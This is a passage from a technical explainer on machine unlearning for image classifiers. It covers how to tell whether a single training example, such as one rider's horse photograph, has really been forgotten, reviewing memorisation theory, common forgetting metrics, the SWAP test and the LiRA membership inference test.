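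*MAGIC* (2025), a method of this type, predicted almost perfectly how a model's losses would change after a random 1% of its training data was removed. Earlier methods' predictions often had a correlation below 0.4 with the true losses. MAGIC did less well when 20% of the data was removed, because the effects of larger removals are no longer additive. Small removals can therefore have predictable effects even where influence functions fail to capture them. But 1% of 50,000 examples is still 500, so these results don't measure one example's trace.

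Influence functions can help identify the kind of training data behind an output even when their estimates of the size of its effect are wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. When a model needed those sentences to answer correctly, the training examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Influence scores are therefore too imprecise to verify the removal of one particular example.

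### One example against the noise of retraining

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train with and without it and compare the results. The company could do this exactly for an average, but training runs of a network also differ by chance, so even the company can't attribute the whole difference to the example.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how the two kinds of variation compare. They used small training sets, with 150 handwritten digits in one and 500 CIFAR-10 pictures in the other, so that they could remove each training picture in turn. For each removal they trained ten networks with the picture and ten without it, and kept the last five saved versions of each. They then measured the change in loss on every test picture and used a statistical test to compare it with the variation between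 models. A low p-value means that the effect stood out from the noise. These are the averages over all pairs of a training picture and a test picture:

| What varied between runs | Digits, mean p-value | CIFAR-10, mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Only the order of the batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. Only the digits met that standard, and only when every run began from the same weights. Larger models had higher p-values. When only the batch order varied, the mean p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a more complex type of image model.

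The exact p-values may be unreliable because their average is 0.692, whereas a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 if removing a picture had no effect. The average is probably higher because the networks with and without the picture started from the same ten sets of random weights, which would make their average losses more alike than the test assumes.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the rider's photograph. The small training sets should have made individual effects easier to see, because in an average, one point among 500 has a hundred times the effect of one among 50,000. But nearly all the comparisons measure how one picture affects the loss on a different picture. A test for the rider's photograph would use the classifier's output on the photograph itself, where the effect is likely to be largest. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some pairs had a consistent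 effect in most of their experiments, so an average over all pairs can hide the examples that leave a clear trace.

A tester can detect a weaker effect by training more models. Suppose the tester compares the average output of models trained with the example to that of models trained without it, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at a 5% false positive rate. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation between runs, about 12 models of each kind are enough. If it is a tenth as large, the tester needs about 1,200 of each kind, and if it is a hundredth as large, about 124,000.

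This takes less computation if the models are trained on different subsets of the data, because the same models can then be used for many examples. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) used 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 data to estimate how pictures influence one another, and examined how the reliability of the estimates depends on the number of models. If a given picture were in the training data of half of 1,000 such networks, the comparison above could detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. This can establish how large a trace the picture usually leaves, but the tester still has only one model from the company to examine.

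Removing an example can also change how much a model's predictions vary from one training run to another, which the average output doesn't show. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted curves to a small set of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also found handwritten digits whose removal had a similar effect, and confirmed this by retraining. An unlearning method that matched only the average would fail for such examples.

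Some newer methods aim for influence scores that depend less on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) measures influence with a hypothesis test that accounts for randomness in training. Across three runs, its scores varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of an earlier method called LESS. Stable scores can still be inaccurate. One of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave much more consistent scores than actual retraining did, which they interpret as overconfidence.

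Randomness in the original training also affects evaluations of unlearning methods, including those that remove whole classes. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) separated the variation due to training the original model from the variation due to running the unlearning method, and found that the original training contributed more for most methods. Training one original model and unlearning from it a hundred times will therefore usually make the results look more certain than they are.

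## Why do some examples leave a much larger trace than others?

An unusual point shifts an average more than a typical one does. In a classifier, the size of an example's trace depends largely on how well the rest of the training data predict its label. If the model can recognise the rider's horse from the other 4,999 horse pictures, her photograph adds little. Otherwise, the model can classify her photograph correctly only by memorising its label.

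Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls this memorisation and defines it as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct label for example i, after training on all the data) − P(correct label for example i, after training without it)

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company trains 100 classifiers with each of two pictures and 100 without it:

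| Picture | Correct with it in training | Correct without it | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider's photograph, with the horse side-on in daylight | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0.03 |
| A horse lying down in fog, seen from behind | 100 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.88 |

A model is only 1.03 times as likely to answer "horse" for the rider's photograph if it was trained on that photograph than if it wasn't. For the photograph of the horse in fog, it is more than eight times as likely, so a correct answer is real evidence that the model was trained on it.

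Feldman also shows that average memorisation equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, because an example left out of training is equivalent to a test example. For Wang and colleagues' classifiers, this gap was about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100, which fits their finding that sample-wise deletions were easier to see on CIFAR-100.

The score depends only on the model's top answer, so a picture with a memorisation score of zero can still leave a trace. For example, it may raise the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.999.

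### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Textbook accounts treat memorisation as a fault, because a model that fits mislabelled pictures and oddities is fitting noise. Yet neural networks routinely reach 95% to 100% accuracy on their training data while doing much worse on new data. Feldman's explanation is that a model often has to memorise to be accurate:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as horses in fields, horses at races and horses in fog. A few are common and a great many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail.
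2. Many rare subpopulations therefore appear in the training set exactly once, and the model may be unable to work out the label of such a lone example from the rest of the data.
3. Some lone examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all pictures, where n is the size of the training set. New pictures of the same kind will turn up, so memorising the label improves accuracy. Others come from far rarer subpopulations, and memorising them gains almost nothing.
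4. From one example, the training procedure cannot tell which case it is dealing with. It has to memorise both kinds or lose the accuracy that the useful ones provide.

In the simplest version of the theory, each subpopulation is a single point and every label is correct. A model's expected error then exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

τ₁ × (number of lone examples that the model gets wrong),

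where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once. If α is the frequency of a random subpopulation, the chance of seeing it exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

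The company could make later deletions easier by limiting memorisation from the start, but the model would probably be less accurate. Differential privacy limits memorisation by adding noise during training, so that no single example can have much effect on the result. In an experiment Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. The loss tends to be greatest for the groups with the fewest examples.

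The theory's main weakness is that nobody observes the subpopulations directly. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind apply to more typical datasets.

### Measuring memorisation

Measuring memorisation directly from the definition would take millions of training runs, because each of the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-100 needs its own set of models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training every model on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then missing from about 30% of the models, so the same models can be used to score every example. They trained 4,000 networks, about 2,800 with each picture and 1,200 without it, which keeps the sampling error of each score below 0.02. The scores are probably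 a little too high for models trained on all the data, because those models learn from a larger number of pictures similar to the one being scored.

They found that 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures (36%) had memorisation scores above 0.25. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Pictures with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

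Feldman and Zhang then tested whether memorised examples help with new pictures of the same kind. In CIFAR-100 they found 888 test pictures whose accuracy depended strongly on at least one memorised training picture, and 774 of these depended on only one. When they removed the training pictures involved and retrained, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 pictures accounted for nearly all of that drop. This is good evidence for the long-tail argument, at least on this dataset.

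In another experiment, they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer 4,000 times on random 70% subsets. Only 38 pictures had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Leaving a memorised picture out of the last layer's training made little difference, because the earlier layers already placed it close to other pictures of its class. An unlearning method that adjusts only the last layer would probably leave most memorised labels in place.

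### Easy and hard examples

Wang and colleagues used confidence instead of the top answer to measure how well models do on pictures they have never seen. For each of 30,000 training pictures, apparently from CIFAR-100, they averaged the probability of the correct label across 128 models that had not trained on these pictures.

| Mean confidence without the picture | Share of pictures | Effect of a correct deletion on confidence |
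|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 27.50% | Very small |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 51.67% | Varies widely |
| Below 0.1 | 20.83% | A fall from near 1 to near 0 |

A model trained on a picture usually gives the picture's label a probability close to 1. For more than a quarter of the pictures, models that never saw them do nearly the same, so deleting one leaves almost no change to detect. Suppose the rider's photograph is one of these, and the original model gives "horse" a probability of 0.999 while retrained models average 0.98. If the company ignored her deletion request, its model's output would still be close to that of a properly retrained one.

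A tester can magnify the difference by comparing the losses, which are 0.001 and 0.020. Wang and colleagues take a further logarithm of the loss for this reason. But this also magnifies the variation between retrained models, some of which may give 0.999 too.

A single query can be informative for the hard pictures. If models trained without a picture nearly always give its label a probability below 0.1, but the unlearned model gives it 0.99, the deletion has almost certainly failed. But the tester needs models trained without a picture to know that it is hard.

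The pictures in between are less predictable, because the mean doesn't show how much the models differ. If the mean is 0.5, the models could all give about 0.5, and then 0.99 would be suspicious. But half of them could give nearly 1 and the other half nearly 0, and then 0.99 would be unremarkable.

A random forget set mixes all these cases, so a method can score well on average even if it fails on the hard examples. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) proposes sorting the forget set by memorisation and comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one in each group. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026) studied networks that classify linked items, and found that unlearning results for randomly chosen items were closer to those for weakly memorised items than to those for strongly memorised ones. Testing on random examples is therefore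 likely to overstate how well a method handles the hardest requests. Some tests target the most vulnerable examples instead.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A low memorisation score can also mean that the training set contains another copy of the example. Suppose the company collected the picture of the horse in fog from two websites and did not notice the duplication. If it removes one copy and retrains, the classifiers still learn from the other and label the picture correctly in all 100 runs. Each copy then has a memorisation score of 0, although removing both would reduce the number of correct answers to 12.

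If a picture appears twice in the training data, retraining without the first copy meets the definition of unlearning, but the model still has all the information the picture provided. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one cannot reveal this problem, because the retrained model also learned from the second copy. The company has to search its training data for copies and put them all in the forget set.

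Near-duplicates have a similar effect and are harder to find. Feldman and Zhang studied how single training pictures affect test pictures, and found that effects above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. CIFAR-100 contains many such pairs. Once the company has deleted the rider's photograph, the photograph is in the same position as one of those test pictures. If it is unusual, a similar shot in the retain set could raise the model's chance of classifying it correctly by 40 percentage points or more.

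*Data Duplication* (2025) describes duplicates as largely overlooked in unlearning research. Paraphrased copies of a text, which may share few words, pose a similar problem for language models.

Repetition also affects how much a model memorises to begin with. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) took models that answer questions about images and trained them on 20 to 200 question-and-answer pairs about one person. The models reproduced the answers much more accurately as the number of pairs grew. The paper argues that several unlearning benchmarks supply too few pairs per invented person for the model to memorise the facts. An unlearning method can then appear to have removed information that the model never learned.

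### Predicting how long unlearning takes

If some examples leave larger traces, an approximate method should need more work to remove them. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, derived a score called the per-instance privacy loss to estimate this difficulty. The score sums a term over all training steps that grows with the size of the example's gradient. An easy example soon has a loss near zero and barely changes the weights, while a hard one may keep producing large gradients.

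For training with added noise, they prove that the privacy loss P(x) is an upper limit on the Rényi divergence between the distributions of weights with and without example x. Rényi divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Unlearning consists of further noisy training on the retain set, and each step reduces the limit on the remaining divergence by a constant factor. If we leave out the terms for training that has not fully converged, the number of steps that is enough to bring the divergence below δ is

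k = A ln(B · P(x) / δ),

where A and B depend on the training set-up. The logarithm means that harder examples need only moderately more work. If A were 20, a tenfold increase in privacy loss would add about 46 steps.

Sepahvand and colleagues tested the prediction as follows:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and estimated every example's privacy loss from 35 saved versions of the model.
2. They ranked the examples and formed five forget sets of 1,000, taken from the bottom of the ranking, the top, and around the quartiles and the median.
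3. They unlearned each set by fine-tuning on the retain set, and recorded how long the model took to come within 5% of a retrained model on measures such as forget-set accuracy and a simple membership test. They ran each configuration ten times.

Forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn, with or without added noise. The same was true on a dataset of house numbers, with a different type of network, and with a second unlearning method. It held for forget sets of 100 and 5,000 examples, but the differences began to shrink at 10,000, where the sets' average privacy losses were more alike. Scores that take less computation, such as the size of an example's gradient at one point in training, correlated well with privacy loss. But the examples that privacy loss ranked as hardest took longer to unlearn than those picked out by the three other scores.

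Part of this result may come from how they measured time. A retrained model probably labels nearly all of the easiest 1,000 pictures correctly, so the original model may be within 5% of it before unlearning begins. They also tested for traces of noise they had added to the forget-set pictures. That measure showed a similar trend, and this objection applies less to it.

The experiments also provide less information about single deletions than the theory does, because the smallest forget set had 100 examples and the measures are averages over the whole set. The theory works poorly for groups, since the limits that Sepahvand and colleagues calculated for the five sets were about the same even though the actual times differed.

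*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It varied the amount of noise in the training inputs so that some models memorised more than others, then applied a method that raises the loss on the forget set. The loss rose faster in the models that memorised more. But the experiment compared whole models rather than examples within one model, and it measured how fast the loss rose rather than how close the model came to a retrained one. The loss on a memorised example may rise quickly at first and still take a long time to reach the level that retraining would give.

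The difficulty of unlearning may depend on more than memorisation. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues, who argue that unlearning is also harder when the forget set is closely entangled with the retain set.

### Fitting the deletion to the example

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, use the differences between examples to give a guarantee for each request. Earlier methods with guarantees typically add enough noise to hide the most influential example that could occur, which is more than most deletions need. In the simplest version of the new method, the company trains without noise and keeps one running total per example:

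new total = c × old total + size of the example's latest push on the weights

The factor c is at most 1, and if it is below 1, early pushes count for less because later training has partly erased them. When a deletion request arrives, the company trains for a few more steps on the retain set and adds noise in proportion to the deleted example's total. In the experiments, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between examples.

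The proofs require a loss with no separate valleys in which training could settle, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The experiments trained a simple model on the outputs of a frozen, pretrained network, so the guarantee does not cover anything the frozen network may have learned from the deleted example. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer experiment suggests that this could be most of what was memorised.

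An example's trace also depends on which other examples are in the training set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is a single threshold, the smallest number labelled "positive" in the training data. Suppose one training set has positives at 3, 4 and 90, and another at 3, 80 and 90. Both give a threshold of 3. Deleting the 90 changes neither model, but deleting the 3 moves the first threshold to 4 and the second to 80.

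An unlearning method that receives only the model and the deleted example has the same input in both cases, so it cannot produce the right result for both. Some versions of gradient ascent work this way, without the retain set. Radić and colleagues prove that a threshold model must store much more about its training data to support such deletions. For up to m deletions, the amount grows roughly in proportion to m, whereas ordinary training keeps only the boundary point. A company that wants to delete examples without using the retain set may therefore need a model that memorises more of its data.

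## What do the usual forgetting scores measure, and what do they miss?

Although some examples leave much larger traces than others, most studies judge an unlearning method by scores that cover the whole forget set at once. These are the common ones:

| Score | What the tester puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gaps | Predicted labels for the forget, retain and test sets | The difference from the retrained model's accuracy on each set |
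| Output agreement | The probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give for the same pictures | An average divergence, which is 0 if the outputs are identical |
| Parameter distance | The weights of both models | One distance, which is 0 if the weights are identical |
| Relearning time | The unlearned model and the forget set | The number of training steps before the model fits the forget set again |
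| Population membership test | Outputs for the forget set, and for retained and test pictures to set the rule | The share of the forget set that the test takes for training data |

On accuracy, relearning time and membership tests, the unlearned model should match the retrained model, so a higher or lower score is not better in itself.

### Accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets

If the company removes only the rider's photograph, test accuracy has almost nothing to measure. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so if the deletion changes the answer to one of them, accuracy moves by 0.01 percentage points. At 94% accuracy, the sampling error is

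√(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 points,

which is 24 times as large.

Comparing two models on the same test pictures removes much of the sampling error, which comes from the choice of pictures. But training runs also differ by chance. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, removed a class from CIFAR-10 with 12 methods and ran each method five times. For 11 of the methods, the standard deviation of test accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.12 points, which is two to twelve times the effect of one picture. Accuracy on the retain set is no more useful, because the original and retrained models usually both score 100%.

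When the forget set is one photograph, a correct answer is weak evidence that the company ignored the deletion request. If retrained models answer correctly with probability 0.94, a correct answer favours "not deleted" by a factor of only 1/0.94, or 1.06. That would raise the probability that the company ignored the request from 50% to 51.5%. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the same model gives the same answer to the same picture.

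With more pictures, the factors multiply. If the forget set held 49 similar pictures and the model labelled all of them correctly, the evidence would favour "not deleted" by about 20 to 1. Forget accuracy can therefore reveal that a method has done nothing to 1,000 pictures, even though it is nearly useless for a single picture.

### Distance from a retrained model

A tester who has a retrained model can compare all the probabilities instead of only the top answers. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for one picture and m is the average of p and q, then

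JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

where the sums run over the labels. The result is 0 when the models agree exactly and about 0.69 when they completely disagree.

This measure does work on a single picture, but the result depends heavily on which retrained model the tester uses. Suppose, as before, that retrained classifiers give the rider's photograph a "horse" probability between 0.60 and 0.95, and that a failed deletion leaves it at 0.99. If we treat the other nine labels as one, the divergence between the failed model and a retrained model at 0.80 is 0.058. The divergence between two retrained models at 0.60 and 0.95 is 0.097. Two retrained models can therefore differ more from each other than a failed model differs from one of them, so the tester needs many retrained models to learn how much disagreement is normal.

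Parameter distance is less informative still. Li and colleagues measured it after removing 1,000 random pictures from CIFAR-10:

| Method | Distance from the retrained weights | Accuracy on the forget set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0 | 90.10% | 92.93% |
| Second-order | 0.0208 | 100.00% | 93.24% |
| PGU | 0.0209 | 94.70% | 92.81% |
| SSD | 0.0208 | 52.00% | 50.14% |
| SCRUB | 0.0360 | 100.00% | 93.26% |

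SSD badly damaged the model, PGU came fairly close to retraining, and Second-order changed almost nothing, yet all three were about the same distance from the retrained weights. Since Second-order barely altered the model, its distance of 0.0208 is probably also the distance between the original and retrained models. None of the approximate methods tested on the same network got closer, so by this measure none of them improved on leaving the model unchanged.

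If the forget set is one photograph, practically none of the distance between two training runs will be due to it.

Relearning time is based on the idea that training can restore a suppressed memory faster than it can create a new one. The tester trains the unlearned model on the forget set and counts the steps until its accuracy or loss reaches a chosen level. If the model reaches that level much sooner than a retrained model does, some trace of the forget set probably remained.

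A retrained model usually gives the correct answer for one ordinary photograph before any relearning, so the number of updates needed to reach a target accuracy would be zero for both the retrained and the unlearned model. A target based on loss avoids this problem, but almost any network can fit a single picture in a few updates. The comparison might then be between two updates and three, and it would change with the step size. Jeon and colleagues also count relearning time among the measures that lack consistency.

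### Population membership tests

Membership tests need no retrained model to run, although interpreting the result still requires one. In the version that Jeon and colleagues used, the tester

1. runs equal numbers of retained and test pictures through the unlearned model and records the entropy of each output, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over several labels;
2. trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart;
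3. applies that classifier to the forget set and reports the share that it takes for training data.

The same rule applies to every picture, however easy or hard. Li and colleagues used five such tests and reported the opposite share, the forgotten pictures that each test classed as unseen. These are the results for 1,000 random pictures:

| What the test uses | Original model | Retrained model |
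|---|---|---|
| Whether the top answer is correct | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Confidence in the correct label | 0.4% | 19.0% |
| Entropy | 1.9% | 23.5% |
| Entropy adjusted for the correct label | 11.9% | 31.4% |
| All ten probabilities | 0.1% | 26.6% |

The retrained model had never seen any of these pictures, but every test classed fewer than a third of them as unseen. This is probably because a good classifier is confident about most new pictures, so the tests class them as training data. The first test also adds no information beyond forget accuracy, since its 9.9% is the retrained model's error rate.

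The tests can give conflicting results for the same model. When Li and colleagues used SalUn to remove 1,000 pictures of one class, the unlearned model still labelled every one correctly, so the first test classed none as unseen. The confidence test classed 99.3% as unseen, compared with 13.7% after retraining. SalUn had apparently lowered the model's confidence in those pictures far more than retraining would. A study that used only the confidence test and treated a higher score as better would rank SalUn above exact retraining. The unusually low confidence might also help an outsider work out which pictures the company had deleted.

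When a population test is applied to one photograph, a result of "unseen" is much stronger evidence than a result of "seen". With random deletions, the confidence test returned "unseen" almost 50 times as often for the retrained model as for the original. An "unseen" result would therefore be good evidence that the company had done something, though SalUn's results show that what it did need not have matched retraining. But the test returned "seen" for 81.0% of the pictures after correct deletion, compared with 99.6% under the original model, so a "seen" result favours "not deleted" by a factor of only 1.2.

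Averaging the verdicts over a forget set can hide a few exposed examples, just as the AUC can. Suppose a test can identify five of 500 forgotten examples with 93% accuracy, perhaps because the model memorised them strongly, and can only guess about the other 495. Its average accuracy is

(5 × 0.93 + 495 × 0.50) / 500 = 50.4%.

The score from pure guessing on 500 examples has a standard error of 2.2 points, so nobody would notice the extra 0.4 points. Tests that build a separate rule for each example can identify more of the exposed examples, but averaging the results would hide those successes too.

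### Information that remains inside the model

Scores based on outputs can also miss information in the network's earlier layers. Jeon and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately superficial unlearning method. They froze all but the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained that layer to copy the original model's outputs with the probability of one class set to zero.

The method took 6.2 seconds. Compared with five published methods, it came closest to retraining on a population membership test and second closest on Jensen–Shannon divergence, with little effect on test accuracy. Yet it left every layer but the last unchanged. Jeon and colleagues report that it also does well on output-based scores when the forget set is a random selection of examples.

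They then tested how much information about the deleted class other methods had left in the earlier layers. They gave each unlearned model a new, random last layer, trained only that layer on 2% of the original data, and measured accuracy on test pictures of the deleted class. The exactly retrained model reached at most 41%, while models from three unlearning methods, including SalUn, reached more than 82%.

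To measure this directly, they propose an information difference index, or IDI. At each layer, they estimate the mutual information I between the layer's output and whether the picture belongs to the deleted class. Mutual information is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The index is

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained),

with both sums over the layers. A value of 0 matches retraining, and 1 means that the model has as much of this information as the original.

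One method they tested fine-tunes only the last part of the network. After it removed five classes from ImageNet, the membership test classified 10.2% of the forgotten pictures as training data, close to the 9.4% for retraining, but the IDI was 0.70. The best IDI, 0.04, came from a method that Jeon and colleagues had designed to remove this kind of information.

These results are about whole classes, and neither test would work for the rider's photograph. A model retrained without it still has layers that recognise horses, so a new last layer would recover the label "horse" whether or not the deletion had succeeded. For random forget sets, Jeon and colleagues change the index to measure how much information each layer carries about the class labels of the forgotten pictures. With only one forgotten picture there is only one label, so this mutual information is zero in every model and the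 index becomes 0/0.

The underlying problem probably extends to single examples, since Feldman and Zhang's last-layer experiment suggests that the earlier layers hold most of what a network memorises.

A tester can sometimes recover information even when the deletion succeeded, so the fair comparison is with what the tester can recover from a correctly retrained model. *Suppression or Deletion* examined 12 methods for image classifiers and found that most had only suppressed the unlearned information, which was still largely recoverable. But much of it was also recoverable after retraining from a pretrained network, because the pretrained features already contained it.

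### A membership score that is zero for retraining

The strongest repair of an aggregate score comes from Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. They start from a flaw in ordinary membership tests, which do not reliably give retraining the best score. If the pictures in the forget set happen to be easier than the test pictures, a test may flag more of them even though the retrained model has seen neither group. Their remedy, called the SWAP test, cancels this bias by running the experiment twice:

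1. Divide the data into a retain set and two other groups of equal size.
2. Train on the retain set and the first group, then unlearn the first group. Record the share of each group that the attack flags as forgotten, and subtract the second group's share from the first's.
3. Start again with the two groups swapped, so that the model trains on the second group and unlearns it. Again subtract the unseen group's share from the forgotten group's.
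4. Average the two differences and ignore the sign. The result is the attack's advantage.

The Unlearning Quality score is 1 minus the largest advantage that any attack achieves. Retraining uses only the retain set, so retrained models have the same distribution in both runs. Any tendency of an attack to flag the first group's pictures raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so its expected advantage is exactly zero.

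Tu and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures. An attack on a retrained model scores the first three pictures 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and the other three 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. It flags any picture that scores at least 0.5. One imperfect unlearning method raises the score of every forgotten picture by 0.1, and a worse one raises it by 0.2.

| Method | Difference when the first three are forgotten | Difference when the last three are forgotten | Advantage |
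|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 |
| Adds 0.1 | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Adds 0.2 | 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 |

A tester who ran only the second experiment could not tell exact retraining from the two failures, because all three give the same result. Subtracting the retrained model's result from the others would not help, since the difference would be zero.

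Choosing two splits at random instead of swapping the groups would not work either. Some pictures would usually be in the forget set both times, and others in the test set both times, so an attack could get a perfect advantage by memorising which were which, without using the model.

They also prove a limit on the advantage for methods with a formal guarantee. Suppose that, for any set of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. The advantage is then at most 2(1 − 2/(e^ε + 1)). For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.10, but once ε exceeds about 1.1, the limit is above 1, which is already the largest possible advantage. In a small experiment with a linear model, the measured advantage fell from 0.010 to 0.003 as ε fell from 0.8 to 0.3, far below the limits of 0.76 and 0.30.

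On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training data removed, Unlearning Quality was 0.993 for retraining, 0.888 for SSD and 0.689 for SalUn. It was 0.587 for a model with no unlearning, and about the same for two methods that changed only the last layer. In this experiment, an output-based score did show that the last-layer changes were superficial.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the score of 0.587 for doing nothing is high partly because the attacks were weak. The definition calls for the best possible attack, but they used the best of a few population tests, so the reported figures are upper limits on the true quality.

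SSD's score may be too high for a related reason. Tu and colleagues also calculated the plain AUC for telling forgotten pictures from test pictures, which was 62.0% with no unlearning and 75.6% after SSD. Chance differences between the groups should be small, since each has thousands of random pictures, but Tu and colleagues treat such reversals as a fault of the AUC. An AUC of 75.6% implies that some cut-off would give an attack an advantage of at least 0.30, which would put SSD's quality at 0.70 or less.

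In principle, the framework can describe a single deletion: one group could contain only the rider's photograph, and the other only one different picture. But each run would then yield only one verdict per picture, so the company might need about 625 rounds of training and unlearning for each of the two arrangements to estimate the advantage with a standard error of 0.02. The definition also lets a tester give more weight to sensitive pictures within a larger forget set.

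Tu and colleagues averaged three models per split, weighted all pictures equally, and removed at least 10% of the training data each time, so readers can learn almost nothing about any one example from the published scores. Even 1,250 rounds would only measure how well the company's procedure works on that photograph, not whether the model the company released had forgotten it.

### Why testers still need averages

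Averages take little compute to measure. The company can find test accuracy by running 10,000 pictures through one model, without training any others. Averages also reveal damage that a test of a single deletion could miss. When Li and colleagues removed 1,000 random pictures, test accuracy was 69.70% with a method called Amnesiac and 69.55% with L-Codec, compared with 92.93% for retraining. When L-Codec removed a whole class, test accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten labels.

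Most membership scores would not detect this failure. A classifier that gives the same output for every picture has an Unlearning Quality of 1, because no attack can tell forgotten pictures, such as the rider's photograph, from unseen ones. Only its accuracy on other pictures would show that the company had destroyed the model instead of deleting one example from it.

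## How can forgetting be tested one example at a time?

A population test works poorly on single photographs because it applies the same cut-off to all of them, even though some are harder to classify than others. A classifier may be more confident about an easy photograph of a horse that was not in its training data than about a difficult one that was. A per-example test instead takes one photograph and compares the outputs of models trained with it to those of models trained without it. The best-known such test is LiRA (likelihood-ratio attack), and U-LiRA is its version for unlearning.

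Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced LiRA and measured how poorly a single loss cut-off can perform. They trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and used its loss on each picture to guess whether the picture was in that half. The guesses were right about 60% of the time. They were always right for the 1% of pictures with the highest losses, but only 48% right for the 1% with the lowest losses, where the test was most confident that the model had trained on the pictures.

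### How LiRA works

LiRA chooses between two hypotheses: either the model trained on the photograph or it did not. By a theorem called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at any given false positive rate divides the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and flags the cases where this ratio is high. Ideally the evidence would be the model's weights, but nobody can calculate how likely training is to produce a particular set of weights. LiRA therefore uses a single number, based on the model's confidence in the photograph's correct label:

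1. The tester trains a few hundred shadow models on random halves of the data, so that about half of the models train on the photograph. The same shadow models also work for every other picture.
2. The tester records the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and rescales it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. The tester fits one Gaussian, or bell curve, to the values of φ from the models that trained on the photograph, and another to the values from the models that did not.
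4. The tester calculates φ for the model under test, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

The rescaling is needed because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where a Gaussian bell curve fits poorly. It stretches both ends of the range, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the rescaled values were roughly Gaussian, while the raw probabilities and the losses were not.

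Assuming a Gaussian greatly reduces the number of shadow models that must be trained, because each curve has only two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation. With this assumption, Carlini and colleagues needed 400 times fewer shadow models to match an earlier test that did not use it. A test that counts how many of N shadow models gave a higher value cannot be set to a false positive rate below 1/N. A fitted curve avoids this limit because it extends beyond the recorded values.

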